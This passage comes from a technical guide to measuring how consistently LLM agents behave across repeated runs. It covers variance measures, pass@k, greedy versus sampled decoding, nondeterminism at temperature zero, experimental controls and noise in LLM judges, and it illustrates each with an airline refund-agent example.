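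Raising the overall average to the power k is even worse. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this generally gives a different quantity from averaging item by item. In the airline's case, the average is 0.77 both before and after the change, so raising it to the fifth power gives 27% both times and would not show the loss of consistency.

Comparing pass@k at different values of k can also help explain an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu tested a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further reinforcement learning, using about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The average success rate rose in every setting, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically clear, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. This fits their interpretation that training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes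 solve. The same comparison could reveal a change in consistency when the mean stays the same, although here the mean rose.

### Variation in the answers themselves

All the measures so far are computed from scores, so they don't capture variation among answers that get the same score. Suppose an agent should approve a refund but instead denies it, escalates it or asks for clarification with equal probability. Every answer is wrong, so W is zero and outcome consistency is 1, even though a customer would find the agent erratic.

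An evaluator can detect this by comparing the answers. If q_a is the probability that the agent gives answer a, the chance that two samples differ is

D = 1 − Σ q_a²

and the entropy is

H = −Σ q_a log₂ q_a

with both sums running over the possible answers. Entropy is zero if the answer never changes and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. The agent that is always wrong in three equally likely ways has a D of 0.67 and an H of 1.58 bits. If the airline's agent can only approve or deny, D is simply 2W, and rises from 0.095 to 0.303, while the average entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.69 bits. With more options, D can be larger than 2W. On an unusual request where the right action has a probability of 0.45 and two wrong actions have 0.30 and 0.25, D is 0.645. It would be 0.495 if all the wrong answers were the same.

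With few samples, D is the safer choice. The share of sample pairs with different answers is an unbiased estimate of D, as it is of W. Entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average, and with five samples it can't exceed 2.32 bits, however varied the agent's answers really are. Entropy gives rare answers more weight than D does, which is useful if there are enough samples to observe them.

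These measures only make sense if the software counts equivalent answers as the same. An evaluator can convert equivalent numbers or database queries to a standard form, or run the queries and compare the results. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses this kind of conversion before counting how often an agent's answers match. It also warns against treating agreement as evidence of correctness. An intervention that replaced three different wrong answers with one repeated wrong answer would lower D without improving accuracy.

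Two free-text explanations of the same refund decision will rarely match word for word, so the evaluator can first group answers by meaning and then calculate D or H over the groups. One way to group them is to ask a second language model whether two answers imply each other. The result depends on how narrow the groups are. If "refund approved" and "refund approved, allow five days" count as different answers, an intervention that only made the agent wordier could appear to make it less consistent.

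A measure of similarity can replace strict groups. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a semantic consistency index to compare the written reasons that language-model judges gave over repeated runs. Judges that assessed an agent's efficiency gave very similar reasons each time. Judges' scores for the quality of an agent's plan were somewhat noisier. In any comparison that relies on such judges, variation in the judging will look like variation in the agent unless the evaluator scores some of the same answers more than once.

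An agent's path to an answer can also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by comparing every pair of runs on a task in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if both runs use each type of action in the same proportions. The second is the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. They average each measure over all pairs and subtract the result from 1, so that higher values mean more consistency.

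Suppose an agent checks the stock, charges the card and ships the order on one run, but charges the card before checking the stock on the next. Both runs contain the same types of action, so the first measure is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so the second measure is only 0.33. If the second run stops right after the charge, the customer could be charged for something that isn't available. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were generally much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order. They note that varied paths can be an advantage where flexibility helps, so an evaluator may prefer to use these numbers for diagnosis and leave them out of an overall score.

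They use the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how consistent resource use is across runs. They average the CV over resources such as time, money and software calls, and take exp(−CV), which is 1 when every run uses the same amount and 0.37 when the standard deviation equals the mean. They include only successful runs, because otherwise an agent that gave up early on some attempts would seem to have unpredictable resource use when the real problem was its failures.

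The best choice therefore depends first on what kind of outcome the evaluation records:

| Outcome | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Corrected within-item variance, W | Report the mean beside it |
| Right or wrong, every attempt must succeed | pass^k with the unbiased estimator | Average over items after calculating it, and keep k fixed |
| Right or wrong, one success is enough | pass@k with the unbiased estimator | A rise can accompany a loss of consistency |
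| Graded score | Corrected within-item variance, with the percentile gap as a supplement | Use the same scale and number of samples throughout |
| Choice among several answers | Share of disagreeing pairs, D | Convert equivalent answers to one form |
| Free text | D or entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | Fix the grouping rule before comparing |
| Sequence of actions | Average edit distance between runs | Different paths may be equally good |
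| Time or cost | Coefficient of variation | Compare successful runs only |

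## Choosing between greedy and sampled decoding

Measuring spread requires several answers to each item, and how much those answers vary depends on the decoder. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to evaluate a model, which are to take one greedy answer per item or to sample several answers and average their scores. Greedy decoding takes less compute and seems to remove chance from the result, but it can miss a large change in the model's probabilities or turn a tiny one into a different answer.

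### Changes that greedy decoding misses

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest raw score. Temperature doesn't change which token that is, because it divides every score by the same positive number. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 2. If the first token is the correct answer, greedy decoding gets the item right at both temperatures, while the success rate under sampling falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Any other intervention that narrows the gaps between the scores without reordering them, whether a new prompt or a fine-tune, would also lower the success rate under sampling on this item and leave the greedy result unchanged.

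Small differences of this kind add up over a long answer. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 50 steps, a sampled answer matches the greedy one about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 0.97 per step, it matches only 22% of the time. If each step has just two plausible tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.3 causes that drop without changing the greedy text. Many departures from the greedy path only change the wording, so these percentages aren't success rates, but they do show how often sampled answers could differ from the greedy one.

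Truncation can make the effect more abrupt. With top-p set to 0.95, the decoder keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.95, so the sampled answer would follow the greedy path every time at both 0.99 and 0.97. If an intervention lowered the top token's probability to 0.94 and the runner-up had 0.04, the decoder would keep both, and only about 12% of answers would follow the greedy path for all 50 steps. An evaluator who doesn't use the same truncation settings as customers could therefore miss the change or overstate it.

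Greedy decoding would completely miss the effect of the airline's new instructions. Suppose it always returns the more likely result, right or wrong, on each request. Before the change, the agent gets the 80 routine requests right and the 20 unusual ones wrong, for a score of 80%. Afterwards, its success rate is 85% on routine requests and 45% on unusual ones. These rates are still above and below one half, respectively, so no request flips and the score stays at 80%, even though W more than triples under sampling. The reshuffling described earlier would flip 40 requests under greedy decoding, although it leaves W unchanged.

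### Changes that greedy decoding exaggerates

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one greedy decoding picks. If the probabilities move from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the greedy text changes at that point and may reach a different conclusion. With sampling, the same shift makes the first token only 0.2 percentage points less likely to be chosen.

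Yuan and colleagues give a real example, from two greedy answers to the same question that were identical up to one word. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Rounding in the hardware caused the difference, without any intervention at all. Someone who saw the two texts after changing a prompt could easily have blamed the prompt. (This matters later for experiments on compressed models, which often involve counting flips.)

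The greedy score can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the airline revises its instructions again and the success rate on the 20 unusual requests rises from 45% to 55%. The sampled mean rises from 77% to 79%, and W stays at 0.1515. The greedy score rises from 80% to 100%, because the success rates on all 20 requests cross one half. Real requests would have a wider range of success rates and would not all cross at once, but a greedy score is always most sensitive to items with success rates near one half and insensitive to the others.

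These examples assume that greedy decoding returns the model's more likely answer, which isn't guaranteed. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of which answer that token leads to. Suppose the agent can start its reply with "Unfortunately" (probability 0.40), "Yes" (0.35) or "Certainly" (0.25). It always denies the refund after "Unfortunately" and always approves it after the other two. Greedy decoding starts with "Unfortunately" and denies the refund, although 60% of sampled replies approve it. If approval is correct, the item has a success rate of 0.6 when sampled and a greedy score of zero.

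The mismatch can also make a model look better. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Qwen2-7B, a small open model. The question asks how many of ten karate classes a boy can miss if his parents have paid $60 and won't sign him up again if the classes end up costing more than $10 each. The greedy answer, 4, is correct, but 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy reasoning was also wrong, because the model worked out that each class costs $6 and then subtracted 6 from 10, which gives the right number by coincidence. A greedy evaluation would count this item as one the model can reliably solve, although its success rate under sampling is about 0.11.

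### Experiments that compared decoding settings

Song and colleagues compared one greedy run with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks. Greedy decoding scored higher on most of them. The gap was small on multiple-choice questions and often large on maths and programming. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, two open models, Qwen2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, had almost the same greedy scores (83.5% and 82.9%), but their sampled means were 72.0% and 81.0%. An evaluator with only the greedy scores would have missed that Yi-1.5-9B gives users much more accurate sampled answers than Qwen2-7B.

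These models are now old, and temperature 1 without truncation is a demanding setting for small models. The spread that Song and colleagues report also can't be converted into W. If answers to different items vary independently, a score on 1,319 problems can have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points between runs. Llama-3-8B's was 2.5 points, so something must have shifted many answers in the same run together.

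A later experiment kept sampling throughout and changed only the temperature. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each multiple-choice question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine times. Four of their models show how differently accuracy and consistency can respond:

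| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1 | Consistently answered at 0.3 | Consistently answered at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 64.5% | 61.6% | 79% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 48.5% | 46.5% | 74% | 34% |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B are close to the pattern in the airline example. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 points, while the share of questions it answered consistently fell by nine points. The consistently correct share fell from 81% to 77%, and the consistently wrong share fell from 15% to 10%. New errors on questions it had consistently answered correctly and occasional successes on questions it had consistently answered wrongly would largely cancel in the average. The smaller models lost two or three points of accuracy and far more consistency. The consistency measure uses the chosen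 option, not the score, so a model that switches between two wrong options also counts as inconsistent.

The same pattern appeared in early work on code. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that programs passed similar proportions of their tests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. It suggested a low temperature because the output varied less, though programs differed between attempts even at temperature 0.

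### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Yuan and colleagues show how rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Their example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many evaluators use to run models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total in either order.

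*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that answers usually vary because of how requests are batched, not because the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation. Hydari and Iqbal summarise the argument: the individual calculations can give identical results whenever the inputs have the same shape, but the shape depends on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. The software may divide up the additions differently for a batch of 8 and a batch of 32. Customers can't see or control the batch, so to them the answer appears to change at random. Simon Willison, a software developer who summarised the work, notes that this happens on other kinds of processor as well as on graphics processors (GPUs).

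The researchers tested the explanation by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the result. According to *The Unseen Variable*, an article about the work, they generated 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The standard software produced 80 different texts, while with the rewritten software all 1,000 answers were identical. The test covered only one prompt on one model, but it shows that deterministic output is possible on a real system.

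The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, was 34% slower on average than normal mode, compared with a 61.5% slowdown reported by Thinking Machines Lab. The deterministic mode also accepts a separate seed for each request at temperatures above zero, so an evaluator can draw 20 different samples with 20 seeds and later replay any of them exactly.

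How much scores vary between greedy runs depends on the model and the task. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also scored each model in two other ways, counting an item as correct if any run got it right, or only if every run did. The difference is the share of items the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. For Mixtral-8x7B on 100 college maths questions, the two scores were 75% and 3%, so its results were mixed on 72 questions. For GPT-4o on a set of logic puzzles, the share was only 0.4%.

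Atil and colleagues used models hosted by others, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. They also found that longer answers tended to be less stable, which makes sense if each extra token adds another chance of a near-tie between candidate tokens.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on hardware they fully controlled, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The supposedly deterministic BF16 score therefore varied about as much as the percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses,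 which has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, although 12 combinations give only a rough estimate. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

The same reasoning model looked much steadier on a larger test. On 500 maths problems in BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, although its text differed between hardware settings on more than 90% of the problems. In FP32, the text differed on 2.2%. Full FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed, so Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing texts below 3.4%.

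Averaging accuracy over several sampled answers reduces variation across hardware settings without special software. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of the same model's mean accuracy in BF16 across these settings was 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times where resources allow, and using FP32 when relying on a single greedy run.

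Repeating the greedy run measures a different kind of variation from repeated sampling. Variation at temperature zero depends on how many near-ties there are between tokens and on how busy the server is. Rounding may often reverse two tokens with probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, but it will almost never reverse two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even though sampling picks the less likely one 10% of the time. Variation at temperature zero therefore matches W only for a product that itself runs at temperature zero on the same service.

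Rabanser and colleagues published consistency scores for agents tested at temperature zero. They acknowledge that this setting may overestimate reliability where a higher temperature gives the best accuracy. A customer who uses the same agent at a higher temperature may see more variation than the published scores suggest.

### Models without a temperature setting

Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting. Rabanser and colleagues state that reasoning models don't expose it, and they kept the providers' default settings for those models. Their repeated runs may therefore include deliberate sampling for reasoning models but not for the others. This would make reasoning models look less consistent, yet Rabanser and colleagues still found them generally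 more reliable.

The restriction comes from the provider's interface, not from reasoning itself. Anyone running an open model on their own hardware can set the temperature, and Yuan and colleagues sampled from two open reasoning models at 0.7. Since interfaces differ and can change with a new version, an evaluator needs to check the documentation for the exact model and record any setting left at its default.

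Where users can set the temperature to zero, doing so may not make outputs as repeatable as they expect. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, a newsletter article by tairc, reports that Anthropic warns in its documentation that outputs can differ even at temperature zero, and that Google Cloud describes a fixed seed as a best-effort mechanism. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which Cui and Alexander had six models carry out the same data analysis ten times in each of several configurations. Some runs at temperature zero reached different conclusions about the research question because the models made different choices about how to handle issues such as missing data.

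If a model has no temperature setting, evaluators can't produce a greedy baseline, but they can still repeat the question. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* did this with GPT-5, which wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. Over three runs, the overall success rate stayed close to 96%, and the researchers concluded that randomness didn't seem to affect the model's overall effectiveness significantly. That is reasonable for the average, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

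### Combining sampled and greedy runs

The main measurement should use the settings that customers will get, including temperature, top-k, top-p and any setting that controls how long the model reasons. If the airline's agent runs at temperature 0.7, W at 0.7 is what its passengers experience, and a test at temperature 1 could find a problem they would never encounter. If the intervention is itself a change of temperature, each side of the comparison uses its own temperature.

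A greedy run before and after the intervention is a cheap addition. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs as a diagnostic control, for example to isolate the effect of a change in the prompt or the tools, and recommend measuring an agent's behaviour in use as a distribution. In a consistency test, the greedy run helps to show whether the model's preferred answers have changed or whether it only departs from them more often:

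| Greedy score | Sampled mean | Within-item variance, W | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of lost consistency, although items may have swapped success rates |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | Induced unreliability that greedy decoding misses, as in the airline example |
| Unchanged | Lower | Higher | The preferred answers are as good as before, but samples depart from them more often |
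| Unchanged | Higher | Lower | Samples stay closer to preferred answers that are mostly correct |
| Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Near-ties went the other way, with little effect on sampled answers |
| Changed | Unchanged | Higher | Induced unreliability, with some preferred answers changing too |
| Lower | Lower | Unchanged or lower | The model has become worse at the task, but no less consistent |

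These explanations are only starting points, because a greedy answer can be atypical of the model, and the greedy score can stay the same while some items change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The evaluator should also compare the greedy results item by item.

If W has risen but the greedy answers have not changed, lowering the temperature may restore consistency. In the airline example, switching to greedy decoding after the change would raise the score from 77% to 80% and remove almost all the variation, with only one answer per request. But the agent would then fail on every unusual request, as it would with unlimited voting. How much a lower temperature helps in practice varies. A later section covers research on lowering it in multi-turn conversations.

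### Reading probabilities directly

If the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator may not need to sample. The probability the model assigns to the correct token is the item's success rate p, and the item's variance is p(1 − p). If the airline's agent had to reply with a single token for "approve" or "deny", the evaluator could read that probability once per request before the change and once after it. The only sampling error in the mean and W would then come from the choice of requests.

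This works only if the interface returns the probabilities and the evaluator adjusts them to match the deployed decoder. To convert probabilities reported at temperature 1 to temperature T, the evaluator raises each one to the power 1/T and divides by the new total. For the tokens with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, temperature 2 means taking square roots before dividing, which gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 again. The evaluator then applies any top-k or top-p limit. If several tokens stand for the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space in front, the evaluator has to add their probabilities.

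Calculating variance from the final token's probability fails when the model reasons before it answers, because that probability depends on the reasoning. Suppose half of an agent's chains of reasoning lead it to approve a refund with a probability of 0.99, and the other half with a probability of 0.01. The final token's probability after any one chain gives a variance of about 0.01. Over all chains, the agent approves half the time, so the true variance is 0.25. The evaluator can estimate this only by repeatedly sampling the whole answer, including the reasoning.

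## Designing the comparison

The airline has chosen W as its measure and will test the agent at the settings its customers get. It now needs to compare the old and new instructions so that only the instructions can cause a difference in W.

### The same items, with fresh samples

The airline should send the same requests to the agent under both sets of instructions. Two separate random groups of requests might contain different numbers of unusual ones, which would shift the mean even if the instructions had no effect. With 100 requests and five samples of each, the standard error of the change in the mean would be 4.4 points with separate groups and 2.8 with a shared one.

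Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, an unpaired analysis can only detect differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Every sample should be a new call in a new session, so that the agent has no record of its earlier attempts. The airline also shouldn't use last month's results as its "before" measurement. If the provider has changed something since then, the airline would attribute the effect of that change to the new instructions.

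### Spreading the calls over time

A model's performance might also change over shorter periods. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Across 6,930 answers, they found no long-term trend but report daily and weekly cycles. The cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper ways to run the model when demand is high, although they didn't test this.

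The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each at a 5% threshold, so around four would pass by chance, and six did. The published figures also imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Independent answers with the reported standard deviation of 0.26 would give 0.0068 without any cycles. The experiment used only one question and one model, so other models could behave differently.

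Even so, interleaving the calls takes almost no extra effort and protects against any drift. If the airline tested the old instructions on weekday afternoons and the new ones at the weekend, a weekly cycle would look like an effect of the instructions. Instead, it can run five rounds at different times over a week, and in each round send every request once under each set of instructions, in random order. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend covering at least one full week with evenly spaced measurements. Drift could still add a little to W, but it would do so in both conditions.

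Batch services, which process a large file of requests at a discount, make drift harder to control. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used one batch job per model and prompt, and couldn't check for drift because the order in which the provider processed the requests was unknown. An evaluator who uses such a service can at least shuffle requests from both conditions into the same job.

### What to hold fixed

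The evaluator should keep some sources of variation fixed throughout the comparison, but can let others vary if the conclusion is meant to cover them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as samples from a larger set, because the evaluator could have used others, and treats the model and temperature as fixed choices.

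The airline should use the same model version, decoding settings, tools, database contents and judge in both conditions. If it is deciding whether to adopt one particular set of instructions, it only needs to test that text. If it wants to know whether longer instructions in general make the agent less consistent, it needs to test several long versions and several short ones.

It should then calculate W separately for each wording and average the results. Suppose the agent always gets a request right with one wording and always wrong with another. W is zero for each wording, but pooling the samples would give 0.25, the same value as for an agent that succeeds at random half the time.

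Differences between prompts can be larger or smaller than differences between samples, depending on what the evaluator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and took 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt. They then divided the variance in the originality of the ideas, and in the number of ideas, among its sources:

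| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |

With only one sample per prompt, an evaluator could easily mistake the variation in the last row for an effect of the prompt. The originality figure probably understates how much single ideas vary, because Haase and colleagues averaged the scores of the dozens of ideas in each response. Some prompts asked for a creative persona or a particular method of thinking, so the second row covers more than neutral rewording.

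The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of its instructions or its temperature. Messing had three models classify 141 existing answers as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Disagreement between the judges over particular answers made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The share from disagreement rises to 87% under another statistical model that Messing tried. Changing the judge between conditions could therefore invalidate the comparison.

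Keeping one judge avoids that problem, but the result then depends on that judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses 350,000 scores from nine judges and shows that adding items doesn't reduce disagreement between judges about particular systems. If the airline doubts the first judge, money is better spent on having a second judge score the same answers from both conditions than on adding items.

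### Three controls

The airline should also compare the unchanged agent with itself, by running the old instructions twice as if they were two conditions and calculating the change in W, to find the noise floor. With 100 requests and five samples of each, the standard error of this change is about 0.013, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 would be within the expected noise. A difference of 0.05 would suggest a fault, such as drift or unequal treatment of the two runs. Anand used a similar control, drawing two extra sets of answers from each of twelve systems without changing any settings, so that the true difference between sets was zero.

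A sham intervention resembles the real one but lacks the part that is supposed to matter. If the new instructions are 300 words longer, the airline can pad the old ones with 300 words of neutral text, such as a company history. If W rises as much with the neutral text, the extra length is probably responsible. For a steering vector, the sham is a random vector of the same size, added at the same point in the model. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single vector might have an unusual effect.

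Changes that seem neutral can affect consistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two answers, using two prompts that asked for the same judgement. The share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points per question between the prompts. Some of this change is chance, because each prompt had only 20 trials on each of ten questions. It may also partly reflect the step-by-step instructions that only one prompt included. Still, without a sham, an evaluator might have credited the whole change to the new prompt's intended effect.

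The last control is a change that should raise W, to show that the method can detect an increase. Raising the temperature is the easiest choice. It should usually work, since Wang found that more of the variance on CRUXEval was within items at temperature 0.8 than at 0.2. If the agent normally runs at 0.7, the airline might use 1.0. A much higher temperature could produce nonsense, and detecting that wouldn't show that the method can find a subtler change.

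If W doesn't rise, the interface may be ignoring the temperature setting or returning stored answers, or the requests may be too easy. For models without a temperature setting, the evaluator can randomly reverse a known share of the recorded scores. This tests the analysis but not the data collection.

The experiment takes five sets of 500 calls, or 2,500 in total. Two sets use the old instructions, and the other three test the new instructions, the sham and the higher temperature. The airline should interleave all five sets.

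### When the judge is inconsistent

Where answers have no fixed key, evaluators often ask another language model to score them. If this judge gives the same answer different scores on different occasions, an evaluator will count that variation as part of W. With graded scores, the judge's variance is simply added to the variance between answers. With right-or-wrong scores, if the judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e,

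measured W = (1 − 2e)² × W + e(1 − e)

A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would raise the airline W from 0.0475 to 0.086 before the change and from 0.1515 to 0.170 after it, so the measured increase would shrink from 0.104 to 0.084. The same judge would give a perfectly consistent agent a W of 0.0475 instead of 0.

The judge's errors can also create a false rise in measured W. If the new instructions make the agent's replies longer and harder to score, the judge's error rate might go from 2% to 10%. Measured W would then nearly double, from 0.063 to 0.120, even if the agent's own consistency were unchanged. The measured mean would also fall by about four points, which would be a warning, but with graded scores the mean might not fall.

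To separate the judge's variation from the agent's, the airline can have the judge score each answer twice, in separate calls. The answer is the same both times, so any difference must come from the judge. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the judge's variance. The airline subtracts this from the W it measured with single scores. In the 5% example, the judge's variance is 0.0475, which leaves 0.038 for the agent before the change and 0.123 after it.

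These values are still too low, because random errors also make good and bad answers look more alike. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts would reduce the judge's error rate from 5% to 0.7% and largely solve both problems.

Rescoring only a few answers would save money but add uncertainty. With 100 answers scored twice, the estimate of the judge's variance has a standard error of about 0.015, roughly the same as the standard error expected for the change in W. With all 500 scored twice, it falls to about 0.007. The airline should estimate the judge's variance separately for each condition, since one set of answers may be harder to score.

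Published experiments suggest that judges are often inconsistent enough for this to matter. Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9% for the two models. When the judges scored each answer on its own on a ten-point scale, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and this variation made up 44.7% of the total variance.

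This was a demanding test, because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. He also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect a preference for one position. Anand found in a separate experiment that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator who uses such comparisons should keep the balance of answer orders the same in both conditions.

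In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each with identical settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges decided whether summaries were faithful to their sources, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

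Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs brought each judge's verdicts on summaries closer to human ones, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off sampling, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between runs, although they conclude that it hurts accuracy. An evaluator who needs a consistent judge therefore has little reason to avoid temperature zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores came from running the judges at temperature 0.7 rather than zero.

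Judge noise is less of a problem for an average than for W. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the full range between models but similar to the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Random errors cancel out in a mean as the number of answers grows. They don't cancel out in W, because the squared errors are all positive, so a judge that is reliable enough for a leaderboard may be too noisy for a test of consistency.

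Rescoring is also limited because it reveals only the judge's random variation under one wording of the scoring instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge's scores for 20 responses didn't change between two rounds. That gave a perfect consistency score, but repeating poor decisions would have given the same result. So the airline also needs people to check a sample of the verdicts.

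### Choosing the number of items and samples

With a fixed budget, taking more samples of each request means testing fewer requests. For the airline, 500 calls per condition could be divided as follows:

| Samples per request, K | Requests, N | Standard error of the change in W | Standard error of the change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.017 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 100 | 0.015 | 2.8 points |
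| 20 | 25 | 0.017 | 4.5 points |

These figures apply if the airline draws its requests at random from a larger stock with the same mix of routine and unusual ones. With two samples per request, the estimate for each request is very rough because the two results can only agree or disagree. With 20, each estimate is much better, but there are only 25 requests, which may not represent the whole stock. Any K from about 5 to 10 works almost equally well for W.

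Using more requests and fewer samples per request gives a more precise estimate of the mean. The airline has to show both that W rose and that the mean stayed the same, so K = 5 is a sensible compromise and K = 20 is a poor one. If the airline cares only about one fixed list of requests and tests all of them, the selection of requests adds no variance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for averages, where the part of the variance that comes from choosing items shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full list. Once the airline is testing the full list, it can spend any extra budget on more samples per request.

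K = 1 can't work at any budget, because estimating W takes at least two samples per item.

Advice on sample sizes often aims at a precise mean and can point to exactly this design. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the number of runs that gives the most precise mean for a given budget is

√( (W × cost of a new problem) / (B × cost of one answer) )

If new problems cost nothing, the formula gives zero runs per problem, which in practice means one. On the coding benchmark in that study, repeating runs began to improve the estimate of the mean only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 answers. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. The researchers concluded that the main reason to repeat runs was to make it possible to estimate the variance components. In their data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted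 the intraclass correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

In the airline example, the rise of 0.104 is about seven times the standard error at K = 5, so 500 calls per condition are plenty. A rise of 0.03 would be only twice the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls.

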